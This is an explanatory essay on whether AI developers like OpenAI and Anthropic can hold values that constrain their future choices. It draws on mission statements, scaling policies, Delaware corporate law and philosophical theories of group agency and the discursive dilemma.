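# Can an AI Developer as an Organization Hold Values That Constrain Its Future Choices?

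## What would it mean for an AI developer to hold a value that constrains it?

An AI developer, or lab, is a company or nonprofit that trains advanced AI models. Some leading developers say they serve a purpose beyond profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls itself a "safety-first company" on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Both warn that the technology they are building could do great harm, so it matters whether these descriptions are true and will stay true.

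Suppose a developer promises today to put safety first. A regulator, a customer or an engineer weighing a job offer has to judge whether the company will still keep that promise in five years. By then other people may run the company, public shareholders may own much of it, and its rivals may have caught up. Even if nobody doubts the founders' sincerity, it is weak evidence of how the company will act then.

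### Values, mission statements, policies and commitments

People who argue about a lab's principles often run together four things that can change separately.

An organizational value is a standing priority that counts as a reason for or against choices in the organization's decision procedures. Those procedures determine what reaches the board, who can stop a product launch and what earns a promotion. Anthropic lists seven values, the last of which is "Put the mission first", and describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". If that description is accurate, this is a real value, because staff use the mission to decide between conflicting considerations. The web page is only evidence of the value, since a company could hold it without writing it down, or publish it and still decide everything by revenue.

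A mission statement gives an organization's purpose. OpenAI's is one sentence long, and a clever executive could defend almost any decision under it, since both racing ahead and holding back might benefit humanity. The wording still has some legal weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that a tax-exempt American nonprofit must describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves the exemption. In the filings Willison collected, OpenAI described its goal in 2016 as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and added the word "safely" in 2022. The 2024 filing has neither. We cannot tell from the tax returns whether anyone inside OpenAI ranked safety differently in those years.

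A policy is a written rule for making a class of decisions, usually with an official who applies it and a procedure for amending it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), or RSP, is the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls it voluntary and "a living document". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP since September 2023.

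A commitment is a public or legal undertaking to act in a stated way. OpenAI made an unusually specific one in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. An outsider could, at least in principle, catch the company breaking this promise, which is hard to imagine with the mission statement.

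Recent events show that the four can change independently. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission but left out its commitment to step aside, which Euronews (2026) reported the company would no longer honor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls its most significant update so far. Anthropic kept the policy but dropped its central pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

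Neither episode proves that the organization abandoned a value. A commitment may express a value or may only be a means to one, and an organization that cares about the end can sensibly give up a means that has stopped working. Anthropic makes this defense, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A developer devoted to safety could believe this argument, and it would publish much the same document as a developer that had stopped caring about safety and found the argument convenient.

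### When a value constrains

A value constrains an organization when the organization makes a different choice than its present leaders, with the same wishes and incentives, would have made if the value had played no part.

A value constrains an AI developer when it changes what the company would otherwise have done. If the chief executive wants to delay a model for more safety testing and investors do not mind, the delay may be an excellent decision, but the value constrains no one, because the company would have delayed anyway. The value does constrain the company if the chief executive wants to launch and a large customer is waiting, but the company delays because its procedures give testing priority over the sale.

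An AI developer's good behavior is weak evidence that its values constrain it. When Anthropic announced its trust, it wrote that public benefit does not conflict with commercial success in most day-to-day decisions. If so, outsiders cannot tell from most of the actions they see whether the company's values constrain it. A value might also go untested for years because the leaders happen to agree with it, yet still constrain their successors. Outsiders therefore need to consider both the company's past choices and the procedures that would apply if its leaders' wishes changed.

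Insiders are better placed to judge what a developer would have done without its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), claims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company made its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it would have without something very like the RSP. Many departments with different priorities had to build filters into live products, deal with customers whom the filters wrongly blocked, and get outside partners to comply. The policy gave them a common goal and an official who followed up on it. Anthropic (2026) also reports that the policy spurred stronger safeguards.

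This testimony is the right kind of evidence, and it comes from someone who saw the work but also had a stake in the policy's reputation. It shows less than it first seems to because, by Karnofsky's account, much of the effect came from coordination, with the policy helping a large organization carry out a goal it had announced. That changed what the company did, but it falls some way short of stopping leaders who want to do something else.

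Karnofsky writes that one of the original hopes for such policies was that companies would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set for themselves. A company that keeps its word only for that reason is responding to an incentive, so under the definition its value has not constrained it. The commitment has instead changed what its leaders stand to lose. That may satisfy outsiders for as long as the company would rather maintain the safeguard than face the embarrassment.

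### Distinctness, persistence and force

For someone deciding whether to rely on a developer in five years' time, a value has to meet three conditions.

A value that constrains an AI developer must be distinct from what its current leaders happen to want. Suppose the chief executive stopped caring about safety. If no director, official or group of staff would then argue for it, and no rule required it, the company's supposed value was only one person's opinion. This requirement is fairly modest, because it leaves open the harder philosophical question of whether a group can hold a value that none of its members hold.

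Persistence requires the value to outlast the people who adopted it. Founders retire, boards turn over, and a company that doubles its staff soon consists mostly of people who were not there when it made its promises. The value's wording can change, but its rank against the company's other priorities has to last. Altman lists "adaptability" among OpenAI's principles and promises openness about when, how and why the principles change. That promise is useful, but it concerns disclosure, and a company could keep it fully while abandoning every other principle on the list.

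The last condition is force, meaning that the value must still decide the choice when honoring it would lose the developer revenue, staff or a lead over competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, made the point about Anthropic's stock market listing in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026): "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A value can have more or less force, and a careful document can show roughly the limits of that force. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar promise if all competitors that have or will soon have such a model also have strong safety measures and its own fall short. If it is level with careless rivals, it promises only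 to "strongly consider" pausing, and this is probably the case in which it would lose most by doing so.

A value can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. ABC News notes that the motto had no legal force, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. A company can keep a motto long after the motto has stopped affecting its decisions. A value can also strongly affect a decision without lasting, as when a founder turns down a fortune on principle and then sells the company to someone with other principles.

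### Who decides things in a company

"Leaders" covers several groups with different powers. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board sets long-term strategy, and it hires and can fire the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and hires the staff. Directors have wide discretion. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts generally will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out to be unwise.

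Shareholders own the company but don't manage it. They can elect, remove and sue directors, and some major transactions need their consent. Anthropic observes that these powers all push a board toward shareholders' financial interests.

Founders can have a lot of influence, but it comes from their jobs, board seats and shares, not from any special legal office. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees ordinarily have no vote, though they can object, report misconduct or leave. Anthropic planned to give its employees a class of stock with votes on a few matters.

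All these people are subject to the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which is the legal document that creates the company. It states the company's purpose, defines its classes of shares and can determine who elects whom. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is not a charter in this sense.

Two legal forms matter for AI developers. The first is the nonprofit, an organization that has a public or charitable purpose and no owners who can receive its profits. Its board must use its assets for that purpose, and tax authorities and state attorneys general can intervene if it does not.

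A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a specific public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company's conduct materially affects.

OpenAI uses both forms. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a PBC with the same mission. Anthropic is a PBC whose trust has the power to elect a majority of the board. Because people other than the chief executive share control of these companies, a test of distinctness that considers only the chief executive is too easy to pass. A priority that the chief executive cannot override may still be only the current wish of whoever can replace the board.

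### Having a value and being bound

In *Group agency and social ontology*, the philosopher Christian List asks whether groups can be "agents over and above their members". Answering that metaphysical question would not tell a regulator whether to rely on a lab's promise.

Even if a company's values are only a way of talking about people, law can bind the company. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Those duties apply whether or not the company holds any values. A charter clause or a trustee's vote can work in the same way, by changing what the people in charge can do.

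Suppose instead that a lab can hold safety as a value of its own. It could still abandon that value, because being an agent doesn't prevent a change of mind. A person who sincerely values honesty at thirty may not at fifty, and an organization could rank safety above revenue for a decade and then reverse the order by a proper vote of its board.

The metaphysical question still has some practical bearing, because written rules don't settle every case. Anthropic found the capability thresholds in its earlier policy far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came close to some of them, and it could not tell from the available tests whether they had crossed, so somebody had to decide what the rule required. Karnofsky warns that people who think a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. Anthropic reports that in the ambiguous cases it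 took the cautious reading and applied the stricter safeguards. Since the written threshold did not settle the choice, either the organization had a priority of its own that did, or the people deciding in 2025 happened to be cautious, in which case different people might read the next ambiguous result another way.

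## Can a group hold a value that its members do not?

Anthropic's caution over its ambiguous thresholds could be the company's own only if a company can have priorities separate from those of its staff. Several philosophers argue that it can, because some organizations are group agents, meaning they form their own beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently.

### What makes a group an agent

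The best-known version of the theory comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who start from an undemanding definition of an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot built to set bottles upright on a table. It scans the table, registers a fallen bottle's size, distance and direction, and moves to lift it. The robot counts as an agent because it has a goal, represents its surroundings, and acts in ways that fit both. A sunflower that turns to follow the sun does not count, because it copes with only one slight kind of variation. This definition does not require consciousness or feeling, so a company could in principle meet it.

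People who act together do not automatically form such an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain to reach it. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about how they are organized determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what each person would have thought of.

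A company has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, which Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans". So there is a fact, though perhaps a vague one, about how it would respond to them, and Pettit thinks this fact survives changes of personnel. Suppose tests show that a lab's new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. If someone who knows the lab's procedures and past decisions can predict what it will do, without knowing who holds which job, then the lab is an agent in Pettit's sense.

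The philosopher Peter French argued for something similar in 1979. He observed that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organization chart that assigns posts and powers, and rules for recognizing when a decision belongs to the corporation and not just to the people in the room. These rules include procedures, such as a proper board vote, and the corporation's basic policies. One director may vote for a merger out of vanity and another because a friend asked. If the vote follows the procedures and carries out established policy, the corporation has merged for its own reason, which may be a reason that moved neither director. French concluded that corporations have intentions and that we can hold them morally responsible. Pettit remarks that French's structure corresponds broadly to what he and List call a group's organizational structure.

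List and Pettit's main contribution was to show that no group can count on forming its views simply by adopting the majority view of its members. This matters because a skeptic could accept the argument so far and still regard "the company's intention" as shorthand for what most members think. If the company only passed on the majority view, anyone who knew the members' opinions on a question would also know the company's, and the company's supposed mind would add nothing.

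### A committee that pauses against its members' wishes

Suppose an AI developer has a three-person safety committee whose rule is to pause work on a model if and only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. All three members accept the rule but read the evidence differently.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Should we pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
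| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Yet if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are inadequate, that it must pause when both are true, and that it should not pause. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different pair of members forms the majority for each premise, and only A belongs to both pairs.

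Legal scholars noticed the problem first, in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) retell a case from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges split the same way A, B and C do.

The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. In premise-based voting, it votes on whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are inadequate, then applies the rule to the results. Both premises pass, so the committee pauses, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. In conclusion-based voting, each member privately decides whether to pause, and the committee counts only those decisions. It then continues work on the model by two votes to one.

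Under conclusion-based voting, the committee cannot tell a regulator which reason it had for not pausing. Its rule commits it to believing that the model is safe enough or that the safeguards are good enough, but a majority of its members rejects each of those statements.

A group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to consider whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the purchase. But each question gets two yes votes, so under premise-based voting the company buys the guard.

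### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this problem if it must also satisfy a few conditions that each look reasonable on their own.

Suppose a group of n members, where n is at least 2, has to judge a set of propositions X. For the committee, X contains P ("the model is dangerous"), Q ("its safeguards are inadequate"), P∧Q ("both are true", which under the rule means a pause) and ¬(P∧Q) ("they are not both true"). Each member i accepts a subset Φᵢ of X. An aggregation rule F turns the members' sets into the group's set, Φ = F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ).

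Three of the conditions require the group to be rational. List and Pettit assume that each member already meets them.

- **Completeness.** The group takes a side on every question. For each proposition φ in X, either φ ∈ Φ or ¬φ ∈ Φ.
- **Consistency.** The group never accepts a proposition along with its negation. For no φ in X are both φ ∈ Φ and ¬φ ∈ Φ.
- **Deductive closure.** The group accepts what follows from its other judgments. If Φ entails φ, and φ is in X, then φ ∈ Φ.

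The others concern the way the group responds to its members.

- **Universal domain.** The rule F gives an answer for every possible combination (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) of rational individual views, however much the members disagree.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which view. If σ is any reshuffling of the members, F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)).
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. Let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 otherwise. Then there is a single function f such that φ ∈ Φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

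The theorem states that no rule F meets all six conditions.

The safety committee example is enough to prove the result for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat any two propositions with the same number of supporters alike. P, Q and ¬(P∧Q) each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept P∧Q by closure, which contradicts ¬(P∧Q). If it rejects them, it must accept P∧Q by completeness, and then P by closure, but it has already rejected P.

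The proof does not assume majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds votes, unanimity and more unusual rules. To extend it to larger odd-sized groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. For even-sized groups, they construct a tie between P∧Q and its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

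Premise-based voting violates systematicity. In the example, "the model is dangerous" and "there should be no pause" each have two supporters, but the committee accepts the first and rejects the second. This happens because the committee counts members' votes on the premises and ignores their opinions on the conclusion. The procedure meets the other conditions in this case. It works for any combination of views, gives every member an equal vote, and always produces consistent results because P and Q are logically independent.

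A group can also give up a different condition, but some of these choices leave it with no views of its own. For example, it can drop anonymity and let one person's judgments stand for everyone's. A lab whose chief executive settles every question has coherent views if the chief executive does, but those views are just the chief executive's.

A group can also avoid the dilemma by limiting disagreement, which means giving up universal domain. List showed that majority voting gives consistent judgments for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. A, B and C can't be lined up this way. When such a lineup exists, the group's judgments are exactly those of the person in the middle. A lab that hires people who think alike may well avoid the dilemma, but its full set of views will be one that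 some member already holds.

The group can also give up completeness and accept only what a very large majority supports. With k questions to decide, any threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The safety committee has three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds. With three members that means unanimity, and the committee would reach no judgment on any question. List and Pettit warn that such a group could rarely get anything done. At an AI developer, the danger might instead be that a launch goes ahead by default. If a scheduled launch proceeds unless the committee agrees to stop it, a committee that can't agree has in effect approved it.

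### Depending on the members without copying them

A group's opinions still depend on its members. List describes the theory as giving group agency "individualistic" foundations. If you know what every member thinks about every question, and you know the procedure, you can work out what the group thinks. The group cannot change its mind unless a member's opinion or the procedure changes.

However, you cannot always work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question alone. Suppose a second safety committee also uses premise-based voting. Its member A agrees with the first committee's A about everything, while B and C both think that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards are adequate. Only A favors a pause in either committee, but the first committee pauses and the second does not, because in the second only A thinks the safeguards are inadequate.

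So a survey of a lab's employees on whether to delay a model would be a poor guide to whether the lab will delay it. You would need their views on the questions that lead up to the decision, and you would need to know which of those views the procedure counts. Someone with only the committee's record could predict the decision better, by seeing that the committee had accepted both premises and was following its rule. This is the practical case for treating the committee as an agent. Reductionists, who hold that every truth about a group's values is a truth about individuals, can reply that the record is only something that individuals wrote and agreed to follow.

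### From judgments to values

The safety committee doesn't yet hold a value that its members lack. A, B and C all accept the rule about when to pause, and the committee's concern for safety lies in that rule. B and C reject only the verdict in one case, because each disagrees with the majority about a fact.

The argument extends to values if the group votes on its priorities in the same way. Suppose three directors are considering a standing rule that safety testing outranks launch dates. They agree to adopt it if the risks are serious, testing would catch most of them and the company can afford the delays. If each director doubts a different claim, all three oppose the rule but premise-based voting adopts it, as with the workers and the electrocution guard. The theorem requires only that the propositions have the right logical connections, so they can be about values, such as "testing should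 outrank launch dates", as well as facts, such as "the model is dangerous".

A related difficulty arises when values take the form of a ranking, as they often do. List and Pettit compare their result with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences. Suppose one director ranks safety first, then staying ahead of rivals, then revenue. A second ranks staying ahead first, then revenue, then safety. A third ranks revenue first, then safety, then staying ahead. By two votes to one, the board prefers safety to staying ahead, staying ahead to revenue, and revenue to safety. These preferences form a circle, so the votes alone give the board no order of priorities. If the company has one, it must come from something else, such as its charter, its past decisions or the person who sets the agenda.

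Even so, a priority that an organization adopts becomes one of its values only if it keeps counting as a reason in later decisions. A board could pass the rule about testing and never think of it again. The way people reason at work helps explain how a priority that nobody personally holds could keep guiding a company.

The philosopher Carol Rovane defines a rational point of view as the thoughts that together form the proper basis for someone's deliberation. Whoever reasons from it has to take all of those thoughts into account and deal with the conflicts among them. Rovane sees no reason why each human being must have exactly one such point of view, as we usually assume. Several people can build one together, and parts of a single person's thinking can belong to different points of view.

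Suppose a manager on a lab's release committee privately thinks the company is too timid. At the meeting, she sets that opinion aside and reasons from the test results, the published policy and the company's mission. For Rovane, this reasoning belongs to the company's point of view, even though it takes place in the manager's head. The company's priorities shape her decision even where she doesn't share them. A judge does something similar when she applies a statute she would have voted against.

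Rovane objects that List and Pettit accept groups as real agents but still treat the individual human being as the natural unit of agency. In Rovane's view, rational unity always takes effort, for a single person as much as for a company. When a group achieves it, its members usually lose some unity in their own lives, because part of their thinking now belongs to the group. Even someone who finds this view too strange to accept can draw a useful test from it. If a lab's researchers, sales staff and policy team each reason from their own premises, and nobody has the job of reconciling them, the lab has no point of view of its own, whatever values it publishes. Rovane also contrasts group agents with political arrangements in which people remain separate agents with their own aims. A board on which each director bargains for a different set of backers looks more like such an arrangement than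 a group agent.

Kendy Hess goes further and drops the requirement that anyone reason on the company's behalf. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), she argues that a corporation's commitments, meaning its beliefs and desires, follow from what its members do, whatever they prefer. Some commitments come from explicit decisions. Others come from distributed decision-making, in which specialists each settle their own part of a question and no one considers the whole, or from a culture that develops without anyone planning it.

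Hess illustrates this with an imaginary company called ACME, which has good environmental habits until it adopts new practices that turn out to do damage. Records of the damage pile up, and so do various costs. Different employees respond to the costs that reach them, and over time ACME may return to its old habits without anyone having intended it. Hess holds that if an employee notices the damage but takes no outward action, the employee has discovered it but ACME has not. By the same reasoning, if an engineer at an AI developer is privately alarmed by a test result, the company does not know of the problem until the engineer tells someone or acts on it.

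According to Hess, members can act on a corporate commitment without knowing it, as long as they would have acted differently without it. This is close to a value that constrains, except that Hess applies the test to all the members and not just the leaders. It also suggests how a lab could hold a value that none of its people hold. For example, a lab might have a launch checklist written by staff who have since left, a standard testing period that every schedule allows for, and a promotion process that rewards careful reports. One employee follows the checklist to get the form signed, and another writes a careful report to get promoted. None of the employees cares much about catastrophic risk, but the company reliably holds back dangerous models.

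Hess remarks that List and Pettit's theory, in which voters all answer the same questions, leaves no room for decisions where most people see only one piece, as in a large company. Hess's account is therefore more realistic about big organizations, but it should worry anyone who hopes that a lab's values will be good. Such a process could commit a lab to launching something every quarter, which nobody there would defend, even while everybody sincerely endorses its safety mission. The mission statement would then be a bad guide to what the company does, even though no one had lied.

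When someone forces a new belief on a company in violation of its existing commitments, Hess does not count that belief as the company's own. She compares the process to brainwashing or hypnosis. She considers such cases extremely unusual, because new chief executives change things gradually and have to negotiate with what is already there. That may be true of most companies. But if a belief were forced on an AI lab this way, outsiders who relied on the lab's caution would lose that protection, whether or not the belief counted as the lab's own.

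A priority can count as a reason in a company's decisions whether or not the company feels anything about it. Some readers will feel that holding a value means caring about something, and that a company can't care because it feels nothing. Hess considers a version of this worry in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) and argues that a firm can act on moral principles, and set those principles for itself, without being conscious. This claim about morality is controversial, and it is stronger than the one that matters for a lab's promises.

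### When members dislike the result

Premise-based voting leads to a pause that B and C both oppose. They may not be willing to accept it, and either of them can easily prevent it by misreporting one belief. B believes that the model is dangerous but that its safeguards are adequate. If B falsely votes that the model is not dangerous, that premise is rejected two to one, and there is no pause. C could get the same result by falsely voting that the safeguards are adequate.

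In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen uses this possibility to object to List and Pettit's theory. Members often have reason to misstate their beliefs on questions they care less about so that the group sides with them on the question they care about most. The group may then form false beliefs. After B's dishonest vote, the committee officially holds that the model is not dangerous, though two of its three members think it is. Moen concludes that treating such a group as an agent does not help us explain or predict what it does. You would predict the committee's decision better by asking what B and C want.

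This is a serious problem for a safety committee, because its members are likely to care far more about whether a model launches than about the wording of a finding. How serious it is in practice depends on the procedure, since B has to know roughly how the others will vote and be able to give a false answer without being caught. A lab could make both harder by requiring written reasons, or by giving the two questions to separate teams that don't take part in the final decision. Each team could still slant its findings if it knew what decision they would lead to.

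Kwok and colleagues identify three dimensions of organizational design in List and Pettit's later work: the quality of the group's judgments, control, and incentive compatibility. A procedure is incentive-compatible when members do best by reporting what they really think. Drawing on sociology and studies of organizations, Kwok and colleagues argue that the theory favors egalitarian companies. If they are right, a steep hierarchy is a poor setting for a safety committee, because an employee who depends on one executive for a promotion has a reason to report what that executive hopes to hear.

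B and C could also simply change the procedure. They are a majority, so unless something stops them, they can switch to conclusion-based voting as soon as they see how the votes on the premises will go. Pettit accepts that a group agent works only as long as its members cooperate. He writes that they must cooperate intentionally but may do so unwillingly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. A company can therefore run for a long time on the cooperation of people who would rather it did something else, but it still depends on that cooperation, which B and C might withdraw.

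Pettit replies that a group that behaves this way will not remain an agent for long. The dilemma can also arise across votes taken months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A different majority may form each time, so the September decision may conflict with the promises the party has already made. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that professes purposes will meet this problem and has to impose the discipline of reason on itself as a group, by checking its new decisions against its old ones and resolving any conflicts. If it just follows the latest majority, its members and the people who deal with it can't rely on anything it has told them. Pettit counts the ability to make and honor commitments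 as an element of group agency.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, explores a puzzle in this account. A collection of people is supposed to become an agent by undertaking to reason together as a group, but it seems that only an agent could do that. Pettit's strangers on the beach suggest a solution, because they act together on a shared plan without yet forming a group agent. The founders of a company could adopt its first procedures in the same way, as individuals who agree on a plan. Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment offers one answer to the separate question of whether such an agreement binds people who join later.

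A harder problem for anyone relying on a lab is that consistency does not favor safety. Having found both premises true, the committee can become consistent by pausing. But List and Pettit point out that a group may also reason backward and reject a premise because it cannot accept the conclusion. The committee could reexamine the evidence and decide that the model is not so dangerous, or it could repeal the rule. Any of these would satisfy Pettit's demand for consistency. The demand does prevent the committee from keeping the rule and both findings while work on the model continues, so B and C would have to record which of them they were giving up.

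## Are an organization's values only those of the people in it?

Only A, B and C acted in the safety committee. They accepted the rule, judged the evidence and voted. If they disliked the result, they could lie about a premise or change the procedure. A reductionist thinks a full account of the committee needs only facts about these members and their relations. On this view, "The committee values safety" is shorthand for a description of its members, just as a statement about the average family describes many families without implying that an average family exists. The statement about the committee can be true, but only because of those facts.

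### Ludwig's analysis

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends this view by analyzing sentences about what groups do. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he responds to what looks like the best case for group agency, the corporation, which seems to keep its goals as different people fill its posts over time.

Ludwig builds on simple cases, such as two people painting a house together. The painting is one event with two agents. Each painter has a "we-intention", an ordinary intention in one person's head that the two of them paint the house by following a shared plan. This account doesn't need to treat the pair as a third agent.

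Institutions add rules and roles. Bratman's review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* discusses the US Supreme Court's 1896 ruling that segregation was constitutional. According to Ludwig, saying that the Court made this ruling means that the ruling was an event whose agents were each of the Court's members in 1896 and nobody else. On his account, a person is a member by meeting conditions in rules that enough of the relevant population collectively accepts. Accepting a rule in this sense means having a we-intention, perhaps a conditional one, in favor of following it.

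Here is how the analysis applies to the sentence "the lab decided to delay the model".

1. "The lab" is a description, like "the president of the United States", and applies to whoever fits it at the time. Miller's review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2021) credits this idea with explaining how an institution can have different members at different times without being something over and above them. So "the lab" means its members on the day of the decision. For a corporation, Ludwig proposes that the members are the shareholders.
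2. "Decided to delay the model" reports an event. Every member of the lab, and nobody else, was an agent of that event, and it was a decision to delay the model.
3. The shareholders never discussed the model, though. A release committee voted on it. The committee is what Ludwig calls a proxy agent, which the members authorize to complete something they are doing together, as when a group announces a policy through a spokesperson. Here the authority passes from the shareholders to the board they elect, and from the board to the chief executive and the committee.
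4. The vote amounts to a decision because enough people accept the rules that give the committee its role. Engineers stop preparing the release and sales staff give customers a new date, each intending to do their part. If nobody treated the vote this way, it would only be a show of hands.

Every agent in Ludwig's account is a human being. He concludes that institutions are not agents, and that what we call a group's decision is only analogous to a person's.

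"The lab delayed the model because it values safety" is harder for the reductionist to explain, because it also gives a reason, which the reductionist has to find in people too. The committee's members may have feared what the model might do, or they may have been indifferent but intended to follow a rule that ranks testing above launch dates. Ludwig argues against adding a value that belongs to the lab itself, because a desire can explain what someone does only if it fits into a large web of other attitudes, and organizations don't have enough of them. He writes that a committee's mind can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

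Bratman admires the book but finds some of its results odd. If a corporation's members are its shareholders, a manager who owns no shares is not one of the agents when the corporation acts. At a publicly traded lab, someone who bought a share yesterday would be an agent of the delay, while the researcher who found the danger might not be. A nonprofit lab has no shareholders. This problem looks fixable, since Bratman reads the shareholder proposal as a conjecture about which rules people actually accept. A reductionist could count directors and staff as members and keep the rest of the analysis.

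People who don't care whether the institution works are harder for Ludwig's account to accommodate. Bratman uses the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's example of a judge who does the job only for the pay. She intends to do her part, but she has no we-intention in favor of the legal system, so by Ludwig's rules she is not a member of the state whose laws she applies. Many employees of a lab may be like this judge. Ludwig doubts that such officials exist. Bratman suggests counting them as members if they are responding to incentives or authority set up for the purpose by people who do have the we-intentions. With this change, most of the people carrying out a lab's safety procedure could be indifferent to it, but somebody would still have to want it to work.

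Miller, who shares Ludwig's individualism, doubts that people who act together need intentions about one another's actions. He imagines a years-long relay around the world in which many walkers first hear of the event when it reaches their country, so they can't have had intentions about what earlier walkers did. A lab's staff are in much the same position toward colleagues who wrote the safety rules and left. Miller also thinks that the duties of a role come partly from the good the institution provides, as a police officer's duties come partly from the need for law and order. If so, a safety officer's duty to stop a dangerous release doesn't depend only on her colleagues accepting it, and it might remain even if they stopped.

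### Bodies, metaphors and blame

An older argument for reductionism comes from the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, who argued in 1983 that only the agent who originates an act, by moving a body under that agent's direct control, can be morally responsible for it. Corporations have no such bodies. If a lab releases a dangerous model, somebody typed the command, probably because somebody else told them to. On this view, the act originates with those people, even though we attribute it to the lab.

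Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also tries to explain why people come to believe in corporate agents. He traces a central argument for them to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium although nobody in it can do so alone, but it is still only a group of people. Similarly, a lab may have a policy of testing every model for a month although no employee has such a policy, but this doesn't make the lab a separate agent. Velasquez adds that believers in corporate agency misunderstand "as-if" intentionality. We can say that a dry lawn is thirsty because it looks as if it wants water, without thinking that it wants anything.

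Caulfield and Laufer (2019) similarly complain that, in the study of corporate crime and business ethics, corporate moral agency too often amounts to "attenuated fictions" and "poor analogies". *Do Corporations Have Religious Beliefs?* takes the opposite extreme, holding that companies have worries and fears and that such descriptions are "not mere metaphors".

If "the lab cares about safety" is a metaphor, it can mislead people even when everyone who uses it is sincere. We expect a person who cares about safety to notice dangers that nobody assigned her to look for, and to worry about them. A reader who expects the same of a company may be wrong. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* goes further and blames the ineffectiveness of corporate social responsibility on the mistake of treating corporations as moral agents.

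Blaming the company doesn't require excusing the people in charge, though some worry that they will use it to avoid blame. An executive who pushed for a reckless launch would much rather have a report fault the lab than name her. We can hold both her and the lab responsible, as we do with both people when one commits a crime on the other's orders.

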